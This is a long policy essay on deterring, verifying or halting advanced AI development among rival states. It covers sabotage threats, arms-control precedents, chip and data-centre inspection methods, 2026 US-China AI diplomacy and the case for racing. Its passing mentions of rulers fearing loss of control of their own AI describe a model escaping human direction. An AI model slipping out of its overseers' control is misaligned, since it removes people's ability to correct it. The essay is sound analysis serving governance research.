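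They also deny that a red line has to be exact. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and no enemy has taken down the American power grid. This comparison supports their argument only somewhat, because perhaps nobody has wanted to black out the United States badly enough to risk it. A regime that expected superintelligence to decide its future would have a much stronger reason to test an ambiguous threat.

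Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of compute, because outsiders can count chips more easily than they can judge how independently a model works. But states would then be deterring one another from most advanced AI, including the useful kinds, instead of only the last dangerous step. A dictator who wants AI for his factories and his police would have to give up much more.

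### Setting it back

Most of the disagreement about whether sabotage would work is about how long a delay it would cause. Engineers save copies of a model during training and can go back to one if something corrupts the work. Abecassis cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's enrichment programme. It was a famous success but probably affected only about 11 per cent of the machines it might have hit. He has also taken part in war games in which players representing the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed both sides, but in the games he has seen, spying, cyberattacks and even missiles never stopped either one. War games are weak evidence because the organisers decide how well an attack works, but they show what people who have thought about the problem find plausible.

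Mazarr thinks a large country is too big a target, and that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja focus more on the supply chain for the best chips, which they think a powerful state could block for months or years.

Whether sabotage would hold a rival back probably depends on how quickly the rival can replace what it loses. An American company can order more chips from Nvidia, but China, if cut off from foreign chips, would have to rely on Huawei. Replacing the equivalent of 30,000 Nvidia B300 chips would take between two and six months of Huawei's entire output, based on estimates for 2026. Russia has no comparable manufacturer and might never replace them. So sabotage would do the most harm to the regimes that are already least likely to reach the frontier.

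### Being believed

A ruler will ignore a threat of sabotage if he expects his rival not to carry it out. Wildeford and Delaney argue that the target can deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate. In 2018 the first Trump administration declared that it might answer a very damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese leader considering an attack on an American AI project would have to weigh the danger of American domination, which is uncertain and some way off, against the risk of a nuclear war that might start the same week. Russia and China would face the same choice if either considered attacking the other's project.

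Even a threat that the ruler believes may not change his mind. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, pointed out that a state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage has lost the project anyway. It might as well carry on and see if the sabotage works. A little algebra shows how strong this objection is. Let stopping be worth 0, success be worth V, and sabotage cost the builder an extra c on top of the lost project. If d is the chance that sabotage succeeds, building is the better bet as long as

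$$d < \frac{V}{V+c}$$

The table shows how reliable the sabotage has to be to deter a builder who values success at 10. The numbers are only illustrations.

| Extra cost of being sabotaged, c | Chance of success needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 91% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 40 | 20% |

In the first row, the builder loses only what it would have given up anyway, so only certain sabotage deters it. A less certain threat can be enough if the saboteur also threatens things beyond the project, such as the builder's power stations or army. Abecassis expects MAIM to need these broader threats, which are also the most likely to start a war. Strategists call threatening only the project deterrence by denial and threatening more than the project deterrence by punishment, and they usually consider denial safer.

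A ruler who fears the AI itself is easier to deter, because success is worth less to him. If V were 2 and c were 1, the sabotage would have to work only 67 per cent of the time. Many governments also dislike risking large investments and would give up even if sabotage were less likely to work than the formula requires. But a leader who thinks he must either rule the world or obey someone who does will accept a very small chance of success.

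Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might race anyway, but think the threat would still be worth making. The state would have to spend money on guards and fortifications that it could have spent on research, and it might avoid the most provocative methods. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know how determined it was. This is a reasonable case that MAIM could slow a rival down, which is less than its name suggests.

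### Would anyone actually attack?

Mazarr and his two colleagues feared that states trying to judge the critical moment would end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash listed the conditions that raise or lower the pressure for a preventive attack and considered how each would apply to AGI. According to the newsletter Import AI, they found an attack most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth, decisive military power and a lasting lead.

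The later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. That makes sense, since a state that already has AGI knows how valuable it is and may be able to attack with few losses, while a state that is behind would have to attack a stronger enemy and could only guess at AGI's value.

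If the democracies halted and China reached AGI first, China would be more likely to attack a project in Russia or the Gulf than Russia would be to attack China's. This reverses the usual picture of MAIM, in which rivals sabotage the leader. Such an attack, or the fear of it, could keep a second regime from building, but that would leave the first regime unopposed.

States that are behind can also steal from the leader instead of attacking it. Mueller suggests that China may be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, steal what it needs and then put the technology to better use. A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's essay treats theft as a form of maiming, because it shrinks the gap that makes a lead dangerous. Dictatorships already steal from each other. North Korean hackers, for example, broke into a Russian missile company. A spy who can get close enough to a rival's model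 to ruin it can probably copy it too, and a copy is more useful to his government than a ruined model. But copying the model leaves two regimes at the frontier instead of one.

### When both sides are closed

Nearly all of this argument is about the United States and China, and the United States is fairly open. American AI companies announce their models, journalists report on their data centres, and employees resign and explain why, so Chinese intelligence officers can learn a great deal by reading. If the rivals were China and Russia, neither could count on such openness, and both of Arnold's mistakes would become more likely.

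Past weapons programmes suggest that regimes could badly misjudge each other's AI programmes. Saddam Hussein hid a large nuclear programme before 1991 and later, when he had none, left his enemies unsure whether he did. A dictator may likewise hide a strong AI programme from saboteurs or exaggerate a weak one to impress his neighbours. A rival who can't tell which he is doing may attack a weak programme or overlook a strong one.

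AI development leaves more visible signs than uranium enrichment. A regime could put a data centre on a closed military base, but the site would still need electricity, cooling and many chips, most of them probably bought from outside suppliers. Splitting the work among small sites would make it easier to hide, and a ruler who fears a coup might already want to do that.

Deterrence also requires someone to tell the ruler that his project is in danger, and his officials may be too frightened to do it. The head of the programme may assure him that the site is secret when foreign spies already know about it. Abecassis's conditions for deterrence include a target who responds to costs and benefits, but even a sensible dictator can't take account of costs that his officials hide from him.

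One-man rule helps the side making the threat, because a dictator can order an attack without a vote in parliament, and a reputation for recklessness may make his threats easier to believe. But the same reputation makes his promises harder to believe, and a threat works only if the victim expects to be left alone after it complies. A regime that gave up its AI would have little way to punish a neighbour who attacked anyway.

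These problems get worse when more than two parties are involved. If someone wrecked a Chinese data centre, Beijing would have to decide whether the culprit was Russia, the United States, India or a rival faction at home. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because a builder who expects sabotage will be deterred whoever commits it. That is true of deterrence, but after an attack the victim may still take revenge on the wrong country. Several states might also wait for one another to act, since all of them would benefit from the sabotage but only the saboteur would risk retaliation.

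The threat between China and Russia would also be one-sided, because Russia has no frontier project for China to sabotage. Russia could threaten China's data centres without fearing for its own, and China would have to respond in another way, perhaps by cutting off the electronics that Russia's army depends on. Hendrycks and Khoja have a different worry about countries with weak AI programmes. If such a country could neither disrupt the leader's programme nor steal from it, it might prefer outright war while it still has a chance.

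If the democracies stopped building advanced AI, they could still threaten the projects of states that continued. The United States would keep its spies, hackers and missiles, and would no longer have an AI project of its own to lose. It might be the state best able to enforce limits on the dictatorships. This weakens the old assumption that nobody could stop the states that continued, but it also means those states would still fear the United States and know that its engineers could resume work on AI.

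### Riding it out

Two 2026 RAND proposals start from the view that threatening to attack AI projects is too dangerous. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to prepare to survive the arrival of AGI, whoever builds it, by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy does not aim to win the AGI race or slow it down. It draws on developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War.

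Under Mazarr's version, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would watch foreign programmes closely, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and strengthen everything from its power grid to its disaster planning. It would also disperse and hide parts of its AI industry so that no single attack could destroy the industry.

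He assumes that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, and years earlier in some fields than in others. If it does, a state that falls briefly behind can recover, and it never faces a single moment when it must attack or submit. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right about recursion, such a moment might well come, and a sturdy power grid would not help much.

Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND paper, that resilience is part of the competition, and that a country that can absorb shocks may do better in the long run than one that takes an early lead. A secure dictatorship could find this attractive, since it suggests that coming second is survivable. Mao made roughly the same judgment about nuclear weapons when he settled for a small arsenal.

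The two approaches conflict because MAIM needs data centres that rivals can see and damage, while Mazarr wants some hidden and all hard to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that an opaque, fortified race would cause panic. A regime that sees a rival moving computers into tunnels can't tell whether the rival fears an attack or is preparing for a breakthrough, which recreates the security dilemma.

Resilience would make two rival dictatorships less afraid of each other, and so less likely to hurry, but it would not give either one a reason to stop. Mazarr's plan includes continued investment, so if Moscow and Beijing both followed it, both would keep building.

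### Stopped, slowed or hidden

Earlier attempts to stop a weapon by threats or force mostly delayed it or moved the work elsewhere. The Soviet threats against China in 1969, Israel's strike on Iraq's reactor and Stuxnet all failed to end the nuclear programmes they targeted. Iraq's ended only after Saddam had lost a war and let inspectors in.

*Against racing to AGI* reaches a similar judgement about AI. It favours deterrence on the whole, because mutual threats slow both sides where a race would speed them up, but it finds a permanent halt implausible. It also warns that if AI projects become well protected against hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would be left, and a state would have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war.

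Secrecy would itself slow a regime down. A hidden programme can't easily hire foreigners, buy chips on the open market or sell its models to pay for the next ones, and scattered computers work less efficiently together. Training a frontier model currently takes an enormous amount of compute, so a regime that hid its programme would probably fall behind. That could change if developers found ways to get the same abilities from far fewer chips, because a project small enough to hide could then keep up with rivals.

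Threats would probably slow rival dictatorships' AI work and drive some of it into hiding, but not end it. Hendrycks and Khoja ask for little more than this. They hope deterrence will hold off a bid for superintelligence for some years, until states can replace deterrence with limits they can verify.

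## Could rival authoritarian regimes agree to stop, and keep the agreement?

Two frightened regimes could hold back from building advanced AI by treaty. They could also hold back without a treaty if each saw that breaking the standoff would do it more harm than good.

### A stalemate without a treaty

George Orwell imagined a standoff like this in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949). Three totalitarian states, Oceania, Eurasia and Eastasia, rule most of the world and are always at war. The hero, Winston Smith, learns why from a forbidden book. Even two of the states together could not conquer the third, so they fight over the territory in between. The fighting uses up goods that might otherwise make ordinary people comfortable and harder to rule. Science has almost died out, because a state that nobody can conquer no longer has to get the facts about guns and aircraft right to survive.

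Orwell's rulers still want better weapons, though. After an atomic war in the 1950s, they stopped dropping atomic bombs, without ever discussing it, because a few more would have ended organised society and their own power. They still make and store the bombs for a decisive moment they all expect. Oceania also pays for research on how to read people's thoughts and how to kill several hundred million people without warning. AI might help with both, so it is probably the last kind of research Oceania would drop.

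*Nineteen Eighty-Four* is fiction, and Orwell decided that no state in it ever gets far ahead. But his distinction between using a weapon and building one is useful. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and everyone would know if one did. A rival's secret project is much harder to detect.

Soviet and Chinese rule softened after Stalin and Mao died. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that the most important reason was the existence of richer and freer countries. News of these countries leaked in, and senior officials, who could travel, lost faith in their own system. A regime can shut out the world, as Albania did and North Korea does, but it then stops learning from others and may fall so far behind that foreigners can remove it at little risk.

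A world government would have no richer neighbour to embarrass it or enemy to overtake it. Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance of a totalitarian world government arising within a thousand years and lasting for at least a thousand more. He put the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not decrease, and at 25 per cent if it fell to one. By his reasoning, the world state that de Garis wanted to enforce a ban on artilects could be more dangerous than a breach of the ban.

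Caplan's argument also suggests that Orwell's stalemate would break down once any rival could win by starting to learn again. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons will still protect their owners, a regime might tolerate some uncertainty about its neighbour's AI. But if an AI breakthrough could disarm the neighbour, each side has a reason to secretly seek one, and retaliation would come too late.

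The risk that one side will start building in secret grows over time. Suppose that two regimes are holding back, and that each has a 3 per cent chance per year (an invented figure) of starting a secret project, perhaps because a new ruler takes over or a general persuades the current one. After 20 years, there is only about a 30 per cent chance that neither has started one. Even quite reliable restraint is likely to fail eventually if nobody can check it. Rivals who wanted their restraint to last would have to let each other inspect what they were doing, which would require some kind of agreement.

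### The ban on biological weapons

In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members promise never to develop, make or stockpile germ weapons. The convention took effect in March 1975 with no inspectors. A country that suspected another of violating it could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet government then expanded its programme. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), describe how Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, convinced the leadership that the new science of genetic engineering could produce better weapons. The government set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that supposedly made vaccines and other medical products. At its height the whole programme employed perhaps 60,000 people, who worked on diseases including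 anthrax, plague and smallpox.

President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States had destroyed its stocks, but many people in the Soviet programme did not believe it. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured the American sites and found no weapons programme. The Americans may have encouraged this mistake, since Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, reported that the FBI had used double agents to convince Moscow that a secret American programme existed.

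It is hard to tell how much this belief mattered. Ovchinnikov wanted money for his field, and thousands of officials had jobs that depended on American cheating being real, so the programme might have grown even if they had all trusted Nixon. But the American halt was genuine, in a country with a free press, and the Soviet officials who mattered most still didn't believe it. Chinese or Russian officials might easily react the same way to an American halt on AI, and they would have even less reason to believe one another.

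Foreign governments were suspicious after anthrax leaked at Sverdlovsk in 1979, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, gave a much fuller account when he defected to Britain in October 1989. By then the Soviet Union had been cheating for most of two decades. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, but Russia's military laboratories never opened to foreign inspectors.

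The biological weapons treaty is close to a worst case, because it has no inspections and a germ laboratory is easier to disguise than a large AI data centre. It shows that a dictatorship may sign a ban and ignore it, and that one side may stay suspicious even after the other has stopped.

### The Chinese-Russian border

China and Russia have kept at least one important military agreement. In May 1991 the Soviet Union and China agreed on most of their eastern border, and Zhenbao, where they had fought in 1969, went to China. In April 1996 China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan agreed in Shanghai to restrict military exercises near their borders and to tell each other about any they held. A year later, in Moscow, they limited the troops within 100 kilometres of the border. China could keep 130,400 there, and the four former Soviet states could keep the same number between them.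 They also agreed to exchange figures and allow inspections. China and Russia settled their last territorial dispute in 2004, and Russia handed over the land in 2008.

Russia sent much of its Far Eastern army west for the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which is good evidence that it trusted the arrangement. The move would have been reckless if Russia had expected trouble from China.

Russia was not clearly authoritarian when it made the troop agreement, since Yeltsin had faced a competitive, if unfair, election in 1996. But Putin has kept the agreement as an authoritarian ruler, and China was a party state throughout. A stronger objection to this example is that the agreement was easy to keep, because troops are visible, a few thousand extra soldiers would not decide a war, and both governments wanted to spend the money elsewhere.

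Dictators have broken agreements when they expected to gain more by breaking them. Hitler and Stalin signed a non-aggression pact in August 1939 and divided eastern Europe between them. Hitler broke the pact in June 1941 by invading the Soviet Union, which he expected to defeat in a single campaign. A regime that thought superintelligence would give it a quick and total victory would be in a position closer to Hitler's than to that of the governments that counted border troops in the 1990s.

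The border agreement also limited how many soldiers each side kept in one place, without requiring either side to stop developing technology. Arms control has mostly worked this way. *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (Tomasik, 2013) quotes the political scientist Ted Greenwood, who concluded in 1986 that no agreement had stopped a technological advance that the United States both wanted and could achieve. Greenwood thought one limit on how many warheads certain missiles could carry might have held back the Soviet Union. He later gave more credit to the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet medium-range missiles, but that treaty removed a known weapon without stopping research. A halt on superintelligence would demand much more, because it would have to prevent people from learning how to build it.

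### Whose promises can a rival believe?

Voters can punish a democratic leader who makes a threat and then backs down, which makes the threat easier to believe. Jessica Weeks argued in "Autocratic Audience Costs" (2008) that party bosses or generals can do the same to a dictator if they are able to act together and foreigners can see that they are. She found that countries resisted about as rarely when a single-party state started a military dispute with them as when a democracy did, but more often when a personalist ruler did.

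That evidence is about threats, and colleagues who would punish a ruler for backing down from one might approve of his cheating on a treaty with an enemy. They would have a reason to object only if they thought the treaty protected them too, for example because they feared losing control of AI or what the ruler might do with it. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser also pointed out in 2012 that many of the disputes in the standard data set involve no threat, which weakens the original finding.

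If Weeks is right, the prospects of China and Russia keeping an agreement have worsened. China is a party state, but Xi removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018 and has no obvious successor or rival. Putin has led Russia since 2000. No group in either country is clearly able to punish the leader for breaking his word.

A change of ruler can end an agreement as well. In a 2009 article on military alliances, Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel found that a non-democracy was more likely to violate an alliance after a leader with a different base of support took over. Such a change made much less difference in democracies. Dictators often stay in power for decades, so a dictator's promise may be safe for longer than one from a president with two years left, but nobody can say when the dictator will be replaced. Democracies can also abandon agreements, as the United States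 did when it left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, three years after helping to negotiate it.

Secrecy adds to these problems because a closed regime can't easily prove that it is keeping an agreement, even when it is. Argentina and Brazil began their mutual inspections only after military rule had ended in both countries. Still, closed regimes have let inspectors in when they wanted an agreement badly enough. Under the 1987 missile treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 missiles and allowed American inspectors to monitor the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk for years. The treaty worked for about two decades. The United States then accused Putin's Russia of testing and deploying a banned missile, and withdrew in 2019.

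### Checking chips and data centres

In the University of Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Ben Harack and colleagues argue that states could check compliance with many kinds of AI agreement, though they would first have to develop and test some of the equipment. The basic idea is to find the AI chips and then check what they are being used for.

Only a few factories can make the best chips, so inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and track it to a data centre. Inspectors could also search satellite images for large, undeclared buildings with heavy power lines and cooling equipment.

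Finding out what the chips are doing is more difficult. One method, which Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, uses the copies of a model that engineers save during training. The developer gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy, which proves that the copy existed without revealing its contents. Later, the inspectors choose one stretch of training at random and run it again on a computer that both sides trust. If the fingerprints don't match, the developer's account of its training is false. Inspectors can also check a random sample of chips for work that the developer did not declare. If a fraction *f* of the chips is doing forbidden work, checking *k* of them finds at least one with probability

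$$1-(1-f)^k$$

If 5 per cent of the chips were being used to break the agreement, inspectors who checked 60 chips at random would find at least one violation about 95 per cent of the time. If only 1 per cent were, the inspectors would need to check about 300 for the same chance. Those are small numbers for a site with 100,000 chips, provided that each check works.

A third method limits the speed of the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a large model together exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips that answer customers' questions need to exchange much less. A data centre with slow connections could therefore keep serving customers but would struggle to train a new frontier model. This method would have worked better a few years ago, because developers now improve models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and learn from the results. Much of that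 work is similar to answering customers' questions, so slow connections would hinder it less.

All these checks cover only chips that inspectors know about. If inspectors missed a tenth of Huawei's estimated production for 2026, they would miss the equivalent of 6,200 to 16,000 Nvidia B300 chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips, each much slower than a B300. A regime with that many hidden B300 equivalents probably couldn't overtake a frontier company, but it might be able to advance past the frontier if everyone else had stopped. Smuggling would make the chip count less reliable, and the limit on compute would have to fall as engineers learned to build equally capable models with less of it.

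Each side would also have to trust the monitoring equipment. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip, so Beijing is unlikely to accept an American device in its data centres without taking it apart first. Russia might insist on doing the same with a Chinese device.

People can report what equipment misses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six layers of checks, three of which depend on people, such as engineers who report violations. These human checks work worst in dictatorships. A Chinese engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret project would risk a long prison sentence, and Pasechnik had to flee his country before he could tell anyone about the secret project he worked on.

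Even imperfect inspections can change a ruler's mind. Suppose he thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that his rival will cheat, and inspectors would catch a cheat 80 per cent of the time. If they find nothing, the chance that the rival is cheating drops to about 12 per cent. With inspectors who catch 90 per cent of cheats, it drops to about 6 per cent. In Katzke and Futerman's example, a ruler who saw a 10 per cent risk of losing control of his own AI had to be at least 90 per cent sure that his rival was complying. Only the better inspectors would satisfy him, though the others would fall short narrowly. If he thought his own AI was nearly harmless, neither would be good enough.

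Somebody would still have to respond when inspectors found a violation. Sabotage is one possible response, but a regime might be more willing to accept inspectors if they did not also choose what to sabotage.

### Civilian and military AI

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic. In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they place AI in what they call the "dead zone" for arms control. A technology falls into this zone if its civilian and military uses look almost the same and it is built into much of the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors then have to look very closely to tell a violation from civilian use, and because the technology is so widely used, a close look exposes many other secrets.

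Inspectors at a nuclear reactor learn a lot about the reactor but very little about the country's tanks or banks, which is partly why governments let them in. Inspectors of a general AI model, however, might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the government uses it. An enemy could use this information to find weaknesses in the army, and a competitor could copy the model. Vaynman and Volpe therefore think an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency would fail for the most capable general models.

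Dictators would also worry that a foreign inspector could discover surveillance of their own officials. The same data centre might process recordings of those officials, many of whom would not know about it.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to make other weapons harder to inspect too. A crewless cargo ship could carry missiles and look no different from one carrying grain, and soldiers might convert civilian drones in hours instead of months. They think governments can resist this trend. In the 1960s, American and Soviet nuclear missiles resembled the rockets that launched satellites. By the 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos at remote sites while the space rockets stood on open launch pads, so outsiders could easily tell them apart. Armies could likewise run their AI on separate networks and special hardware, or mark it so that inspectors could recognise it.

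They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies to set such rules. Companies might join for access to government contracts and markets. That incentive would matter less in China, where the government can order companies to comply. The bigger limitation is that members would agree to keep military AI recognisable but could still make it as powerful as they liked.

The dead zone is also a smaller obstacle to a halt than to a ban on military AI. A halt to training models above a certain size would apply to banks, universities and armies alike, so inspectors would not need to work out who would use a model. They would still see things that governments want to hide, but methods such as Shavit's are meant to reduce how much they see. Vaynman and Volpe also say that AI lacks the specialised factories through which governments can control some other technologies. That seems wrong for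 frontier AI while so few factories can make its chips.

### Where China and Russia stand in late 2026

China has put most of its diplomatic effort into a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the 29 founding members include Russia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia, and the stated aim is "beneficial, safe and fair" AI. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) adds that Xi promised 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. None of the announced aims would require a member to stop building anything, so the organisation looks better suited to spreading Chinese AI than to restraining it.

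It is also outside the United Nations, although the UN secretary-general attended the signing. China says it wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman repeated this in September and said Beijing would also keep talking to Washington.

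China and the United States held their first AI dialogue during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A few days later they announced a permanent one. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their two statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" wherever the Chinese one uses "AI". The difference mostly reflects Trump's preferred wording, but the two governments would have to agree on a definition of superintelligence before they could ban it.

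US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. A week after Bessent's speech, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel for reporting AI incidents or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

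Trump and Xi went slightly further in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. Xi and President Biden had made a similar statement about nuclear weapons in November 2024. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the new pledge will work. It is hard to see how either could check the other, since an officer who approves whatever a computer recommends is technically involved. The pledge also restricts only how the two governments use military AI and lets them keep improving it, much like the atomic truce in Orwell's novel.

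In 2018 China told a United Nations meeting that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them.

At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In public, the dictatorship was keener on an agreement than the democracy. But Xi risks little by calling for coordination while Trump refuses it, and a country that is behind has an interest in slowing the leader down. The only way to find out whether Xi means it would be to offer him a specific limit with inspections.

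China may also carry out any agreement slowly. It is on course to buy the soybeans it promised the United States for 2026, but has bought only a fraction of the other farm goods. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), said the Chinese "won't fulfil their side of a promise all at once" because they had learned their lesson. A new American rule on AI chips took effect on the day of the summit, which helps explain this caution. Governments that trust each other this little might be better suited to an agreement made up of small steps, each taken in response to the other side's last one. But those steps would take years, and an AI breakthrough might come sooner.

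Russia has mostly followed China on general AI and resisted limits on military AI. In December 2024 Russia, Belarus and North Korea cast the only votes against a United Nations General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which 166 countries supported. Russia is using drones heavily in Ukraine and would not want to give them up.

When Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Xinhua's full text of the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) also covers oil supplies and the International Criminal Court, but does not mention AI.

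China and Russia have not publicly proposed any limit on each other's AI. An agreement between the two to halt would be one-sided, because Russia has no frontier programme to give up. Russia could offer cheap gas in return, or a promise not to interfere with Chinese data centres, but China would probably want something from the United States instead.

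## Does this give democracies a reason to race?

Suppose that dictatorships really would keep building advanced AI whatever the democracies did. The democracies still might not have a good reason to race. *Against racing to AGI* defines a racing country as one whose main aim in AI policy is to reach AGI before anyone else. Such a country rejects rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow everyone else's. The argument for racing has four premises:

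1. Authoritarian states would keep building advanced AI after a unilateral halt by the democracies.
2. They would reach a decisive capability, meaning AI powerful enough to give them a decisive strategic advantage.
3. Their success would be worse than the added risks of a race.
4. Racing makes their success less likely.

The argument needs all four, and even then it shows only that racing is better than stopping. Several other policies lie between the two.

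### The case for a democratic lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence to bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and he thought China could still build it first. He feared that a dictator who had it could stay in power for good, because robot police and soldiers would never turn against him.

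Aschenbrenner also thought a lead would make AI safer, because the leader could give up part of it to work on safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes him as writing that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver." With a lead of two years rather than two months, a country can spend six months fixing a dangerous system and still come first. Once America was clearly winning, he wanted it to offer China a deal. America would leave the Chinese government alone and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in return China would accept rules on safety and on who could build the technology.

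Dario Amodei proposed something similar in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly, protect its supply chain and keep chips from its adversaries. It would then offer the benefits to more and more countries in return for their support, until the holdouts were better off joining. His 2026 essays call for a slower pace, so he no longer fits the definition of a racer very well. He still insists, however, that authoritarian states must not come first.

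Both men want a lead partly so that they have time to be careful. But a lead improves safety only if the country that holds it is willing to use some of it to slow down. A government that sees every month of delay as helping China will never do that, however far ahead it is.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* identifies other gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. The United States would then have to frighten China into accepting its terms, or disarm China and overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. The plan also depends on an American government that cares about safety, and the paper finds little evidence that the Trump administration does.

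### Would authoritarian states continue?

This premise is easier to satisfy than the claim about rival dictatorships, which requires two regimes that fear each other. A democracy would have reason to worry if just one regime, most obviously China, kept building advanced AI, whatever its motive.

China would almost certainly keep building AI for its factories and police, since it wants AI for these uses whatever America does. It is much less certain to go on to build superintelligence. Its current behaviour is a poor guide to what it would do if America stopped, because a halt would give Chinese leaders less to fear but also a chance to get there first.

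Other builders might carry on too. A 2020 survey that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most had far less compute than frontier AI now requires, so the count is a better measure of how many people want to build AGI than of how many could.

### How much do followers depend on the leader?

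China's best models have trailed America's by seven to nine months on average, even though Chinese companies have far fewer chips. An American halt could still slow China down, because its companies would lose the advantages of following a leader. *Against racing to AGI* reports an argument by Miles Brundage and Grace Werner that extra compute and data bring smaller and smaller gains, so pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up with it. A follower can also read the leader's published methods and skip the experiments that failed. Even when the leader publishes nothing, its new products show the follower what is possible.

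Followers also learn from the leader's models through distillation. Some American legislators want a law against this. PolicySoup's *S. 5252 (119th) Legislative Design* lists a bipartisan Senate bill, introduced in August 2026, to stop foreign adversaries from extracting key technical features of closed American models.

A follower could steal the model itself. *Against racing to AGI* describes five levels of security, the highest of which could withstand a determined attack by a powerful state. Most AI companies were thought to be at level two or three in 2025, and according to the paper, a quick fix was unlikely to take them to level four or five within months. Finally, the evidence on China's AI industry showed that its top models have relied on American-designed chips.

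A simple example shows why this dependence matters. The numbers are illustrative and do not estimate China's real position. Measure AI capability in months of progress at the leader's current speed. The follower is eight months behind the leader, and a decisive capability lies 36 months ahead of the leader. While the follower is behind, it copies and so moves as fast as the leader does. Once it passes the point where the leader stopped, it has to do its own exploring at some fraction *g* of the leader's speed. If the leader keeps moving, the follower gets there in 8 + 36 = 44 months. If the leader stops, the follower needs

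$$8+\frac{36}{g}$$

months.

| Follower's speed when exploring alone | Arrival if the leader keeps moving | Arrival if the leader stops |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of the leader's | 44 months | 44 months |
| 80% | 44 months | 53 months |
| 40% | 44 months | 98 months |
| 25% | 44 months | 152 months |

At 40 per cent, the halt delays the follower by four and a half years, so a leader that races may be speeding up its rival's progress. But the leader still reaches advanced AI first if it keeps going, and never reaches it if it stops for good.

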